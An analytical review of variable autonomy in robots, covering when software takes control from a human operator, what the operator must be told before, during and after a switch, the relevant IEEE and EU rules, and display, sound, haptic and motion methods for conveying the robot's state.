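When one operator supervises several robots, her attention is the main limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of nine robots needs help once every four minutes and each request takes her 20 seconds. She is then busy for 180 of every 240 seconds. If she also spends eight seconds reading an explanation for each request, she needs 252 seconds, and requests start to pile up. An explanation that works for one robot may therefore be too long for nine. She first needs to know which robot can't wait, and can ask for the reason after choosing it.

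With more operators, it is harder to tell who caused a change in a robot's behavior. In *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021), Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues had 18 students work in pairs, and each pair used tablets to direct nine robots that moved objects to a goal. If both students commanded the same robot, it followed the later command. A student could therefore see a robot she had commanded turn away because her partner had redirected it, not because of a fault or a decision by its software.

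The researchers compared four interfaces. One gave no feedback, one showed each robot's status and the partner's commands in the middle of the view, one put panels and a log of the partner's last three actions at the edges, and one combined the second and third. Students rated how well they understood their partner's intentions and actions. Their ratings differed significantly between the interfaces, and were highest with the combined interface and lowest with no feedback. The ratings don't show whether the students understood correctly. The study also doesn't establish what a single operator with nine robots needs, since she has no partner to keep track of.

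Some changes of control need little explanation. Padmanabhan Poti and Stanton note that explaining may bring no discernible benefit when the risks are negligible, or when everyone knows and accepts them. This is probably true of a robot vacuum cleaner that resumes cleaning by itself after somebody steers it round a chair.

### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it means that people decide when a weapon may use lethal force and are responsible for that decision. Methnani and colleagues apply the idea to AI in general. They argue that having a person present is not enough, because she may lack the information to judge what the system is doing or be unable to influence the part that is going wrong.

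They adopt two conditions from earlier work on the idea. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. For example, a rescue robot should wait for an injured person to crawl past even if that delays the robot. A switcher that measures only lost progress cannot take this into account. The second, tracing, requires that what the system did can be traced back to at least one person who knows about and accepts the responsibility.

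Methnani and colleagues argue that variable autonomy helps to meet these conditions because designers have to decide which functions can change hands, who may transfer them and in what circumstances. The designers can then make a particular person responsible for each function and give that person the information the role requires. If something goes wrong, others can find out who was responsible and ask that person to account for it. Methnani and colleagues call this accountability by design.

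Variable autonomy does force some decisions into the open, as the argument claims, but designers can make those decisions and still leave responsibility vague. The rules of EMICS specify exactly when the software takes over, but not who is answerable for a bad takeover. It could be the operator who couldn't refuse it, the researchers who set the threshold, or whoever chose to use the switcher in that building. Somebody has to assign that responsibility separately. Methnani and colleagues would agree, since they want designers, developers, operators, bystanders and policymakers all to have explicit roles.

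Methnani and colleagues use Apple Card as their worked example. Customers complained that its lending algorithm gave men much higher credit limits than their wives, and staff could not explain the results. Applicants had to wait six months before they could appeal. New York's financial regulator did not find unlawful discrimination, but criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to appeals. Methnani and colleagues argue that, with variable autonomy, a person who understood the system could have taken over a disputed decision and been accountable for it.

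This is a good example of failed tracing, but a credit decision can wait until the right employee has read the file. The hardest problem with robots is that there may be no time for this while they are moving.

### Control that comes too late

Suppose an inspection drone is flying at five metres per second when its navigation fails ten metres from a wall. The software hands control to the pilot, who has been watching another screen. She has two seconds, and needs five to work out which way the drone is facing. The log will record that she was in command when the drone hit the wall, so she gets the blame for a crash she never had a real chance to prevent.

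Methnani and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They say that whoever receives control must be capable, available and authorised, and warn that assuming a person can take over at once can be disastrous in high-risk situations. The drone's handover does not meet that standard, so they need not count it as meaningful human control.

But the reply shows that Methnani and colleagues' three values of accountability, responsibility and transparency are not enough for meaningful control. Even if the drone had explained its navigation failure perfectly, and the pilot had agreed in advance to answer for whatever happened under her command, she would still have had only two seconds to act. Meaningful control also requires enough time, and the paper offers no method for working out how much. It is a conceptual argument and doesn't test a handover.

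One remedy is to separate command from responsibility briefly. If the pilot needs five seconds to get ready, responsibility for a crash in the first two should lie with the people who designed the handover or approved its use. Requiring her to press a button to accept control would at least show that she had noticed the handover, but it would not prove that she was ready, since people may press a button just to silence an alarm.

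The objection has less force for a slow ground robot, which can usually stop and wait for its operator.

### Guidelines from responsible robotics

Methnani and colleagues present variable autonomy as a way to make AI responsible. But Reinmund and colleagues ask how to design variable autonomy itself responsibly, because changes of control create their own risks. An operator may be unprepared when control returns to her, or may take it back when she is the wrong person to have it.

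They offer eleven guidelines. Seven concern the way a team works:

- choose a set of ethical principles
- decide what the robot is for, beyond performance
- identify the people it affects besides its users
- assess the ethical risks
- recruit study participants who resemble those people
- let them help to design the study
- evaluate the robot with established measures and with interviews

For the risk assessment, they recommend BS 8611, a British standard that lists 20 ethical hazards. The other four guidelines concern the robot: who may start a change in its autonomy, which functions change, how far designers specify the changes in advance, and what triggers them.

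Fixing changes in autonomy in advance could help with late handovers. In a scheme by Small and co-workers, designers assign a level of autonomy to each part of a task before the robot starts, and the robot changes level as it moves from one part to the next. An operator would know beforehand that she will have to drive the robot at the third valve, and a certifier could examine every planned switch. This suits an inspection route that the robot repeats every week. Such a plan is rarely possible in rubble, and a plan that nobody can alter is dangerous when conditions change. Reinmund and colleagues therefore suggest a compromise in which designers fix some levels and the operator or the software can adjust others during the task.

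The choice of trigger can conflict with privacy. HierEMICS uses a webcam to estimate whether the operator is paying attention, which may be acceptable in a control room. In a care home, a similar webcam could film residents, visitors and staff, most of whom never agreed to operate a robot. One practical reason for the guideline about stakeholders is the need to ask those people what they would accept.

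Robotics projects have applied several of the guidelines separately. One team used BS 8611 to assess a disinfection robot in an Irish hospital. But Reinmund and colleagues say there is no primary research yet on responsible robotics and variable autonomy together, so nobody knows how much the guidelines would improve a handover.

### What IEEE 7001 requires

The draft standard describes transparency in terms that an assessor can check. Each group of people has its own scale, from 0 for no transparency to 5 for the most. Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two scales as they apply to robots.

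| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
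| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if … ?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

A level 1 recording of the drone crash would show little more than the drone hitting the wall. An investigator could probably work out from the level 2 log when the pilot began to steer. Level 3 should record the software's decision to hand over control, and level 4 should record the reason for that decision, such as lost navigation.

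Even the highest level, as Winfield and colleagues summarise it, does not explicitly require a record of what the pilot's screen showed or when a warning sounded. An investigator needs both records to judge whether the pilot had real control, so a useful log would also record each warning, the moment she acknowledged it and her first movement of the controls. Reinmund and colleagues are exploring an "ethical black box", a robot's version of a flight recorder, and say they still have to work out how to include changes of autonomy.

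The scale for users has a similar gap, because a robot could explain its last action and predict its next one without ever displaying who is in control. For the general public, the draft's starting requirement is that an autonomous system identify itself as one at the start of an interaction. That announcement becomes out of date if a remote carer takes over halfway through, so a robot with variable autonomy would have to update it at every relevant switch.

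A robot "complies" if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so one with a suitable manual could qualify. Winfield and colleagues call a bare claim of compliance misleading and want makers to state the level for each group, chosen after an ethical risk assessment. In their example, a fictional hospital cleaning robot gets level 3 for investigators. Its designers leave out the reasons for its decisions because it has few behaviours and does not learn. The case for level 4 is stronger for a robot that can take control from a person, because any dispute will probably be about why it did so.

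The final standard, IEEE 7001-2021 (IEEE, 2022), covers all autonomous systems and gives care robots as an example. According to Reinmund and colleagues, the final version distinguishes non-expert users from domain experts and "superusers". That is an improvement for variable autonomy, because a trained rescue operator and a care-home resident need different explanations.

### What European law requires

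Unlike the voluntary IEEE standard, the European Union's AI Act is binding. Its strictest duties apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically. Article 13 requires makers to supply instructions and to design the systems so that the organisations using them can interpret their output. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the systems effectively while they are in use, including by understanding their limits, staying alert to the risk of relying on them too much, overriding them and stopping them.

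These articles cover much of what an operator needs, but Article 14 gives designers no minimum time for a handover, though one could fairly argue that nobody can oversee a drone "effectively" with two seconds' notice.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties and changed how they apply to robots. It moved machinery to a part of the AI Act under which most of the Act's provisions do not apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation. Medical devices stay under the AI Act. A robot that meets the conditions for high risk is now regulated as follows.

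| Robot | Source of the high-risk duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue, inspection or care robot that counts as machinery | New requirements under the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Assistive or care robot that counts as a medical device | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Robot with a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |

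Many robots will not meet those conditions. For machinery and medical devices, the AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must require third-party assessment. The Act also excludes systems built solely for military use or scientific research, so it would not cover many of the robots in the variable-autonomy literature.

The omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component. Under its recitals, software has a safety function if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended only for convenience, automation or better performance. A switcher that takes over when the radio link fails, to keep the robot from hitting someone, would have a safety function. A switcher that its maker sells only as a way to finish sooner would not, even though a badly timed takeover could also injure someone.

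The Machinery Regulation already requires machinery with self-evolving behaviour that works at varying levels of autonomy to communicate its planned actions, such as what it will do and why, to operators in a form they can understand, where relevant. A switcher with fixed rules, like EMICS, appears to fall outside this requirement.

The law firm Cobalt points out that the transparency obligations in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, despite the other delays. One of them requires makers to ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This could matter for a talking care robot, but it does not require the robot to tell a resident when a remote carer takes over.

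Existing models may be exempt from the high-risk duties for longer. Under the AI Act, a maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the duties begin may keep selling identical units without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private care home could therefore buy a new assistive arm in 2029 that does not have to meet the Act's requirements on logging, transparency or human oversight.

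## What must the operator be told before, during and after a switch?

The AI Act leaves designers to work out what an operator needs to know when control passes between the person and the robot. In *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, Holder, Huang and colleagues say that a transfer of control should be clear to both, give whoever receives control enough time to prepare, and include any relevant background. Designers can work out more detailed requirements by starting from what the operator has to decide.

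### From decisions to information

When the software is about to take over, the rescue operator can allow it, refuse, or correct the robot's destination. While the robot drives, she has to decide whether to intervene. When control is about to return to her, she has to decide whether to stop what she is doing. Each decision depends on a few facts, and the screen can omit anything that would not change a decision.

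| Information | Decision it supports | Failure it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Which level is active, and who may change it | Whether to steer, and whether to expect a takeover | Mode confusion |
| What triggered the switch | Whether the switch makes sense | Conflict for control |
| The robot's inferred goal | Whether to correct the destination | Conflict for control |
| Its ability and confidence in the present conditions | Whether to leave it in charge | Over-reliance or disuse |
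| What it will do next | Whether to stop it | Automation surprise |
| What she must do, and how soon | Whether to drop her other task | Late handover |
| How to refuse or reverse the switch | Whether to let it go ahead | Repeated overrides |

An operator can know which autonomy level is active without knowing who or what has the authority to change it. If the screen reads "teleoperation", the operator knows that her joystick works, but not that the software may take control ten seconds later. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, argues that if a robot can override its users, they should know that it can, and why and when it might.

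People can misread even a simple robot state. For *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who work with robots in jobs such as search and rescue, fruit picking and mine inspection. One, who made aircraft parts alongside a robot, said they had disrupted the process because they mistook the robot's motionless planning state for a breakdown. A rescue robot that has just taken over may also stand still for a moment while it plans a route.

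An operator who starts the switch also needs to know the reasons for the robot's behaviour. Several interviewees described a robot that was slowly climbing a rocky slope. Operators took over and forced it up the slope, and it rolled over and broke the drone it was carrying. They had misjudged the ground, which was hard to gauge from the interface. If the robot had slowed because of the rocks, a message explaining this would have given them a reason not to take over.

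The robot's ability depends on where it is. Lyons gives the example of a search robot whose sensors detect signs of life less reliably in mountains. An operator who knows this can send a different robot or a search party, or let the first robot continue and treat its results with caution.

Confidence is harder to convey because a robot can be unsure of several things at once. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research needs with military operations in mind, reports a scheme by Endsley and Jones that separates four kinds of uncertainty. For a takeover by the rescue robot, they would be:

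- uncertainty about the data, such as noise in the laser readings
- uncertainty about what the data mean, such as whether the operator is heading for the sign
- uncertainty about what will happen, such as whether the robot will fit through the doorway
- uncertainty about the decision, such as whether taking over will turn out better than leaving her in control

A single figure such as "80 per cent confident" would not show whether the uncertainty is about her destination or the doorway. She can correct the destination in a second, but uncertainty about the doorway may mean she has to watch.

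The software may also be confident when it is wrong. The National Academies point out that some systems cannot recognise when they are near their limits. In Birmingham, the expert planner's map did not include the box that narrowed a doorway, so any confidence figure based on that map would have been too high. Endsley and Wickens, whom the National Academies cite, recommend showing what information a system included in its assessment. A note that the planner was using only the floor plan would have given the operator a reason for doubt.

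The operator needs to know what she must do and how soon. One person Senaratne and colleagues interviewed imagined a robot announcing that the ground ahead was difficult and adding, "So you better take control." This message gives a reason and an instruction, but it omits a deadline and what the robot will do if nobody responds. The operator can finish marking her floor plan if the robot will stop and wait, but she has to take over immediately if it will drive on.

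### The situation-awareness-based transparency model

The best-known list of what a robot should show its operator comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sort what an agent (a robot or a piece of software that acts with some independence) should display into three levels, based on the three parts of situation awareness:

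- Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. For the rescue robot, this might be "driving to the office centre".
- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it considered, such as "no progress under manual control".
- Level 3 is what it projects will happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain the projection is, such as "arriving in 20 seconds, if the floor is clear".

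For Chen and colleagues, the goal of transparency is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the robot's reliability, so they do not expect transparency to raise trust in every case. For example, an operator who learns that her robot handles doorways badly should trust it less at doorways.

They describe good calibration in terms from signal detection theory. Accepting the software's decision when it is correct is a hit, and overriding a correct decision is a miss. Accepting a wrong decision is a false alarm, and overriding a wrong one is a correct rejection. When the software drives away from the hazard sign, taking back the controls is a correct rejection. When it has slowed the robot for a ledge that the operator can't see, the same action is a miss. Counting overrides doesn't distinguish between the two, so a display that reduces overrides is an improvement only if it reduces the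 mistaken ones.

Their scheme also includes a case where the software is wrong and the operator overrides it but makes her own mistake. This could happen at a doorway that neither can steer the robot through. An explanation may show her that the robot is failing but not what would work.

Each part of situation awareness builds on the one before, because an operator has to notice something before she can understand it. The levels of the transparency model, however, are independent. Chen and colleagues suggest that under time pressure an operator may need only levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and the projected outcome.

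At the hazard sign, a projection such as "Driving to the office centre, arriving in 20 seconds" would be enough, because the operator would learn from it that the robot is about to leave, and she wants it to stay. But suppose the software takes over because the laser has found a ledge that the camera does not show. She would see the robot turn away from where she was steering it and read that it will soon arrive somewhere else. She might take the controls back and drive it over the edge. The projection would not warn her, because it covers only the robot's plan and the danger is in hers. Designers can safely leave out the reason for a switch only where the operator can judge the switch by its outcome.

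The borders between the levels can also be unclear. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for infantry. In one experiment, the mule's level 1 display included the strongest current influence on its reasoning, and its level 2 display added the top "motivator" behind its actions. It is hard to see why the first counts as a state and the second as a reason. The model works better as a checklist than as a measure of how transparent a display is.

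As a checklist for switching, the model has two gaps, one of which is that it doesn't cover who has authority. It assumes that an agent proposes or acts and a person decides whether to intervene. The 2018 paper says that the human is often the final authority in mixed-initiative systems, especially in the military. If that never changes, there is little need to display it. But EMICS could take control without the operator's approval, and she could take it back. A display could cover all three levels of the robot's plan to drive to the office centre without telling her that the software was about to take control or that she could refuse.

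Lyons's "teamwork model" comes closer to covering authority. In it, the robot conveys which tasks are its own, which are the person's and what level of autonomy it is working at. But this describes only the current division of work, and the operator also needs to know who can change it.

### The robot's picture of the operator

The other gap concerns the goal that the software assumes the operator has. EMICS drove away from the hazard signs because it still used the office centre as the operator's destination. The three-level model would display the office centre as the robot's goal, but she might not realise that the software was also using it as hers.

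Lyons distinguishes two kinds of transparency. Robot-to-human transparency covers the robot's purpose, tasks, methods and surroundings. Robot-of-human transparency covers what the robot has detected about the person, such as signs of workload, frustration or fatigue. For example, if the robot detects that the operator is overloaded, it might recommend a higher level of autonomy while she recovers.

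The 2018 paper similarly extends the three-level model. The mule's display shows its assessment of what its human teammates are doing. If the squad has taken cover but the display shows them still moving, a soldier can see that the mule's next decision may be based on a mistake.

The soldier needs a way to correct the mistake. The mule's developers planned to add controls for this, such as one for changing how much weight the mule gives to different constraints. The 2018 paper describes a planning agent that reports which constraints it has considered, so that a person with better information can tell it to ignore one. The operator at the sign would need a similar control, such as a button that makes the software ignore lost progress while she inspects something.

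Researchers call this exchange bi-directional transparency. Holder and colleagues define it as the ability of both people and machines to get the information they need about the team, understand it and project what it implies. They note that far fewer studies have looked at how machines get information from users than at how machines inform users.

Corrections matter especially when the software estimates the operator's state of mind. One person interviewed by Senaratne and colleagues pointed out that an operator might be overloaded because the robot had "gone haywire". Giving the robot more autonomy, as Lyons suggests for an overloaded operator, would then make things worse. Another interviewee worried that a switch based on the operator's state could discourage her by implying that she was performing badly. Messages could help with both problems by reporting something the operator can check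 and explain, such as "You are facing away from the screen", rather than a judgement that may be false, such as "you are not paying attention".

### One takeover, moment by moment

Suppose the operator has stopped to read the hazard sign while the robot's destination is still the office centre. The switcher works like EMICS, but it also gives five seconds' warning before it takes control and has a "hold" button that keeps her in command. The messages below are untested illustrations.

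| Moment | Message | Failure it would help to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | "If the robot stops making progress, the software will drive it to the last destination you set. Press Hold to prevent this." | Surprise at the first takeover |
| She stops at the sign | "You are driving. Destination: office centre." | Mode confusion, or a wrong destination that nobody notices |
| Five seconds before the takeover | "No progress. Driving to office centre in 5 s. Hold to stay." | Conflict for control |
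| She presses Hold | "You are driving. Takeover off for 2 min." | Doubt about whether her refusal worked |
| She does not respond, and the software takes over | "Robot driving to office centre. Move stick to take back." | Mode confusion |
| The robot detects a narrow gap ahead | "Gap may be too narrow. Stopping in 20 s. You will need to drive." | Late handover |
| The robot stops at the gap | "Stopped. You are driving. Box on left, not on map." | Losing track of the robot's surroundings |
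| Debriefing | "Took over after 12 s without progress. Destination used: office centre." | The same conflict on the next mission |

The warning before the takeover covers most of the list in a few words: the trigger, the inferred goal, the next action, the time left and how to refuse. The briefing has already explained that the software is allowed to take over, so the warning doesn't have to. Senaratne and colleagues' interviewees also wanted short, explicit messages instead of beeps. Their example, "low battery going home", gives a reason and a next action.

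The warning also helps the software distinguish inspection from neglect, which EMICS could not do. An operator who is reading a sign can press Hold. If she has forgotten the robot, she will do nothing and get the takeover she needs. This will sometimes fail, because she may be too absorbed in the sign to notice the warning, or may press Hold out of habit to silence it. The hold should therefore expire after a couple of minutes, with another warning before any takeover. Otherwise an operator who pressed Hold and then turned to her floor plan could leave the robot standing indefinitely.

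At the Birmingham robot's top speed, a five-second delay loses at most two metres of travel, which is worth accepting to avoid a conflict. Designers could avoid the delay by issuing the warning earlier. With EMICS's settings, a stationary robot's smoothed error, starting from zero, passes half its maximum on the 12th update and triggers a takeover on the 22nd. A warning at the halfway point would give ten updates' notice without delaying the takeover. However, it would also go off during every pause that ended between the 12th and 22nd updates, when no takeover was coming. Interviewees told Senaratne and colleagues that people start to disregard audio alerts when there are too many.

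A countdown is the wrong choice if waiting is dangerous. If the robot is rolling towards a stairwell, the software should stop it at once and give the reason afterwards.

### Moving explanations to quieter times

Even short messages take the operator's attention away from the sign, the floor plan and her team. Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that the usual idea of transparency, taken literally, does not make sense. People use automation to save mental effort, and in most circumstances they cannot save any if they have to stay aware of everything the automation is doing and why. The operator of nine robots in the previous section, who fell behind once she had to read an explanation with every request, is an extreme case.

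Miller's alternative starts from delegation. When a person hands over a task, the instructions create a framework for what the two sides need to tell each other later. He has since argued that much of the remaining explanation belongs before or after the action. In the National Academies' summary of his position, people in demanding military environments will be too overloaded to review an AI system's performance as it works, so they should get the information in training, planning and briefings, or in debriefings and reviews. Holder and colleagues use Miller's term for this, "displaced transparency".

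A plan agreed in advance can give the operator much of the information she needs. Suppose the team has decided that the robot will spend ten minutes searching a corridor, then search the offices in order, and will wait beside any victim it finds. Seven minutes in, the operator knows roughly where the robot is, why it is there and what it will do next, without reading any messages. This covers part of each of the three levels in Chen and colleagues' model. The robot has to report only departures from the plan while the radio link works, and if the link fails, the operator has to rely on the plan alone.

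There is good evidence that debriefings help people. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled studies covering 46 samples and 2,136 participants, and found that debriefings improved effectiveness by about 25 per cent compared with control groups. It is unclear whether a robot's account of its own decisions would help as much, since people in a debriefing can ask each other what they meant.

Some explanations are also more useful afterwards. A person who worked with an apple-picking robot told Senaratne and colleagues about wanting to ask it why it had stopped. The cause might be excessive force on a joint, which might come from overly tight planning constraints. An operator could use that answer to adjust the settings before the next run.

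For this to work, the training has to be honest. Holder and colleagues say that trainers from the company that made a system often use data perfected for demonstrations and highlight what the system does well. They recommend training people with real data from where they will use the system, and letting them see its failures before they meet them on the job. For the rescue operator, that would mean stopping at a practice hazard sign and letting the software drive off. She would learn in a minute what the robot does when she pauses, and could practise refusing.

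### What no briefing can foresee

A briefing can cover the rule that lost progress triggers a takeover, but not every situation in which the rule will give the wrong result. A team that prepared from the Birmingham floor plan would not have known about the box in the doorway. A plan also shows only where the robot should be. If the robot has been stuck behind a fallen cabinet since the third minute, an operator who relies on the plan will confidently misjudge its position.

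A further objection applies to systems that learn. According to the National Academies, Endsley and others argue that people's understanding of such a system is likely to go out of date, which makes real-time information more important. This does not affect EMICS, whose rules are fixed, but it would affect a switcher that keeps adjusting its estimate of how often the operator intervenes. Such a switcher might wait for her in the morning and take over at once in the afternoon.

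The National Academies distinguish "display transparency", a real-time view of what a system is doing, from "explainability", an account of the reasons behind an action. In their committee's opinion, when time is short people will decide mainly from the display, and explanations will mostly help them understand the system better next time. When there is time to read an explanation, both can affect the decision. The committee leaves to future research which information belongs before, during or after an action, and whether an interface should present it continuously, in sequence or on demand.

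When to tell the operator something about a switch of control depends largely on how quickly that information changes. Who may override whom, how to refuse a switch and what the robot is generally bad at usually stay the same throughout a mission, so they belong in the briefing. The active autonomy level, the inferred goal, the next action and the time left can change within seconds, so the operator needs them on the screen. Information about the robot's ability belongs in both places, because the briefing can cover its trouble with doorways in general but not with the particular doorway ahead.

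Miller's argument helps most with the trigger. An operator who has learnt the rule needs only the words "no progress" to understand a takeover, while a newcomer would need a sentence or two. The earlier explanation makes the message short enough to read, though the message is still needed. If the software has taken over for a reason nobody expected, such as a gas reading that never came up in training, the operator needs a longer message, and the robot should stop somewhere safe while she reads it.

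### How much does she need to know?

The list so far has been the same for every switch, but Senaratne and colleagues argue that the awareness an operator needs changes during a mission. Their framework compares the required level of awareness with the operator's actual level. They draw the requirement as a band because learning something slightly early or late often does no harm. Problems begin when the operator's awareness leaves the band, which can happen in five ways.

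| Gap | What it means | Example at a change of control |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | She realises late that the robot needs her | She notices a minute later that it has stopped |
| Loss | She never realises | She marks her floor plan until the battery runs out |
| Inaccuracy | She believes something false | She thinks it is stuck when it is planning a route |
| Incompleteness | She knows only part of what she needs | She knows that it took over but not why |
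| Excess | She knows more than she needs | She studies sensor readings while it crosses an empty room |

According to the interviews, people need more awareness when the surroundings are difficult, the stakes or time pressure are high, or they have more robots to supervise. They need less when the robot is reliable. A rescue operator whose robot is driving itself along a clear corridor might need only its position and destination. As it approaches rubble, she also needs to know how well it can handle the rubble and whether she will soon need to drive.

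More autonomy generally reduces what the operator has to know, but two interviewees who had used a mixed-initiative robot in simulation said it sometimes did the opposite. They had to notice when the robot changed its level of autonomy and judge whether its choice was right. One said that if they disagreed with the robot, they had to "fight for control" by switching back and forth. So a designer who removes information from the screen whenever autonomy is on may remove it just when the operator needs it to judge whether the robot was right to take over.

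All 16 interviewees, 14 of whom worked in robotics research or engineering, agreed that the awareness they needed varied. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had explained the concept and asked how the required level fluctuated, which invites agreement. The interviewees described many cases of noticing things too late or misunderstanding them, but gave no specific example of harm from knowing too much. The case for hiding information therefore rests more on general arguments about workload than on these interviews.

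Designers also cannot yet measure the required level during a mission. Senaratne and colleagues suggest that interfaces could estimate it from the task and the robot's condition, and estimate what the operator knows by tracking her eyes or letting her talk to the robot. The interface could then add information only when she is missing something. One interviewee proposed leaving out an audio alert if the operator had already noticed the same information elsewhere. But an eye tracker only records where she looked, and she may have looked at the word "autonomy" without taking it in, so an alert about whether she or the robot is driving should sound even if the tracker shows that she looked at the display.

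## How can a robot show its state and explain its decisions?

After deciding what the operator needs to know about a switch, a designer has to choose how to convey it. Some methods continuously signal the robot's state through a screen, a sound, the joystick or the robot's movement, while others give the reason for a single decision.

### Screens, overlays and sound

The simplest continuous signal is a mode display, such as a label or a coloured border that shows who is driving. It suits traded control, which usually has only a few levels. In shared control, the robot's share of the command, α, can take any value from 0 to 1, so the display has to be a bar or a dial. This shows only how the system weights the operator's and the robot's commands. At an α of 0.75, the robot may still go exactly where the operator steers because the planner's command matches hers, so she also needs to see the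 planner's goal.

Augmented reality can show this by drawing the robot's plans over a camera image or the scene itself. Hagenow and colleagues describe work by Mullen and others that used augmented reality to show what help a robot planned to give and its uncertainty about the person's intentions. For the rescue operator, software could mark each place she might be heading for, with brighter markers for more probable places. If the hazard sign had no marker, she would know it was missing from the software's list.

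An overlay is only as accurate as the robot's estimate of its own position. If that estimate is half a metre out, the planned route may appear to run into a wall, and the operator may blame the planner for a positioning error. Overlays are also no use to a rescuer on site without a screen or headset.

An operator who is looking down at her floor plan can still hear the robot. Speech can tell her more than a tone, but it takes longer. The previous section suggested the warning "No progress. Driving to office centre in 5 s. Hold to stay." This takes 4.8 seconds to say at 150 words a minute, so she would hear "Hold to stay" just before the robot drove off. Playing a tone and showing the words on the screen would give her more time to react.

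### Force feedback

Like the steering wheels in haptic shared control, a joystick can push the operator's hand towards the command that the planner would give. In a simple version, the force is

F = k(u_r − u_h)

where u_r is the planner's command, u_h is the operator's and k sets the strength of the push. In the first section's example, the operator asked for 0.8 metres per second, while the planner had detected a ledge and commanded 0.2. The difference is −0.6, so the stick pushes back. If thick mud were slowing the robot, the planner would still command 0.8 and the stick would not push. She could therefore tell the ledge from the mud without looking at the screen.

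A force can also represent the level of autonomy. Zhang and others, cited in Hagenow and colleagues' review, used haptic feedback this way and found that it could improve the user's experience. But many systems already use forces to warn of collisions. If one joystick does both, a push to the left could mean an obstacle on the right or that the software has inferred a goal on the left.

Delay makes the forces less useful. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a 2018 review, notes that a slow link degrades the operator's sense of the remote surroundings. If the signal takes half a second to return, a robot moving at 0.4 metres per second travels 20 centimetres before she feels the push and may already have reached the ledge.

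Engineers who build remote-control systems use "transparent" in another sense, to mean that the operator feels what the robot touches and does not notice the machinery in between. Guidance forces reduce this kind of transparency. A control stick that pushes the operator away from a ledge makes the robot's intentions clearer, but the added force makes it harder to feel the ground through the stick.

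The operator also cannot feel forces in the joystick unless she is holding it. If she lets go to mark a floor plan, she would need a wearable device or some other signal.

### Legible and predictable motion

People near a robot need no equipment to watch how it moves. Motion is legible if a watcher who doesn't know the robot's goal can work it out early, and predictable if it matches what a watcher who already knows the goal would expect. Legible and predictable motion can require different paths.

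Suppose a robot is heading for the left of two doorways ten metres ahead, one a metre to each side of its centre line. The predictable path is a straight line. After moving three metres forward, the robot is only 30 centimetres left of centre, and a rescuer might not yet know which doorway it will use. On a more legible path, the robot would move the full metre to the left in those first three metres and then drive straight ahead. This adds about 11 centimetres to the journey, or 0.3 seconds at the Birmingham robot's top speed.

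The legible path helps the rescuer, but the operator who chose the left doorway expects a straight line and might mistake the early swing for a steering fault.

Jonnavittula and others applied a similar idea to shared control, in a system that Hagenow and colleagues also review. Their robot changes its movements to show how it interprets the person's input. If a user steers an assistive arm towards a spoon and the arm makes an exaggerated move towards a cup, she can see the mistake early, though this helps only if she has time to stop the arm.

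Rubble may leave a robot no room for a detour. A robot also can't explain its reasons through motion, and when stationary it gives no warning that it is about to drive off. It could first turn on the spot to face its destination, to at least alert someone standing beside it.

### Reading out the rule

A rule-based switcher can easily give a reason because the software can record which rule it applied, so no other program has to infer it. After EMICS takes over, a message template could turn the two conditions of its rule into "No progress towards the office centre, and not reversing".

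The fuzzy boundaries make the message less exact than it sounds. When EMICS takes over from an operator who has stopped, the smoothed error is about 0.074. On the curves that Chiou and colleagues published, this error is "large" to a degree of 0.47 and "medium" to a degree of 0.38, and a developer would want both numbers.

Showing the operator the gap between the two degrees as a measure of confidence would be a mistake. The error builds up gradually and the switch happens as soon as "large" exceeds "medium", so the gap would be small at nearly every takeover from a standstill, whether the operator had fainted or was reading a sign.

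### Why now, and not earlier?

The 2018 review lists the questions that DARPA, the US defence research agency, thinks an explanation interface should answer. The first is "Why did the system do that and not something else?" The others are when the system succeeds, when it fails, when the user can trust it and how she can correct an error. Reading out a rule does not show whether the takeover is likely to succeed.

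An answer to the first question is contrastive, meaning it explains a decision by comparing it with an alternative. Software can produce one by comparing the recorded inputs for the two cases and reporting only the difference that changed the result.

For example, an operator gets stuck in a corner and backs out without interference. Later she stops at a hazard sign, and the software takes over. She asks why it did so now and not in the corner. With illustrative values, the record might show this:

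| | In the corner | At the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed error | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Speed | −0.2 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Rule | Large error, reversing | Large error, not reversing |
| Result | Operator keeps control | Software takes over |

The error is the same in both cases, so the answer can leave it out: "In the corner you were reversing. Here the robot was standing still."

The answer depends on which moment the operator compares with the takeover at the sign. The robot was also standing still ten updates earlier. If the operator asks why the software did not act then, the difference is the error, which was only 0.052, so the answer is "The robot had not been still for long enough."

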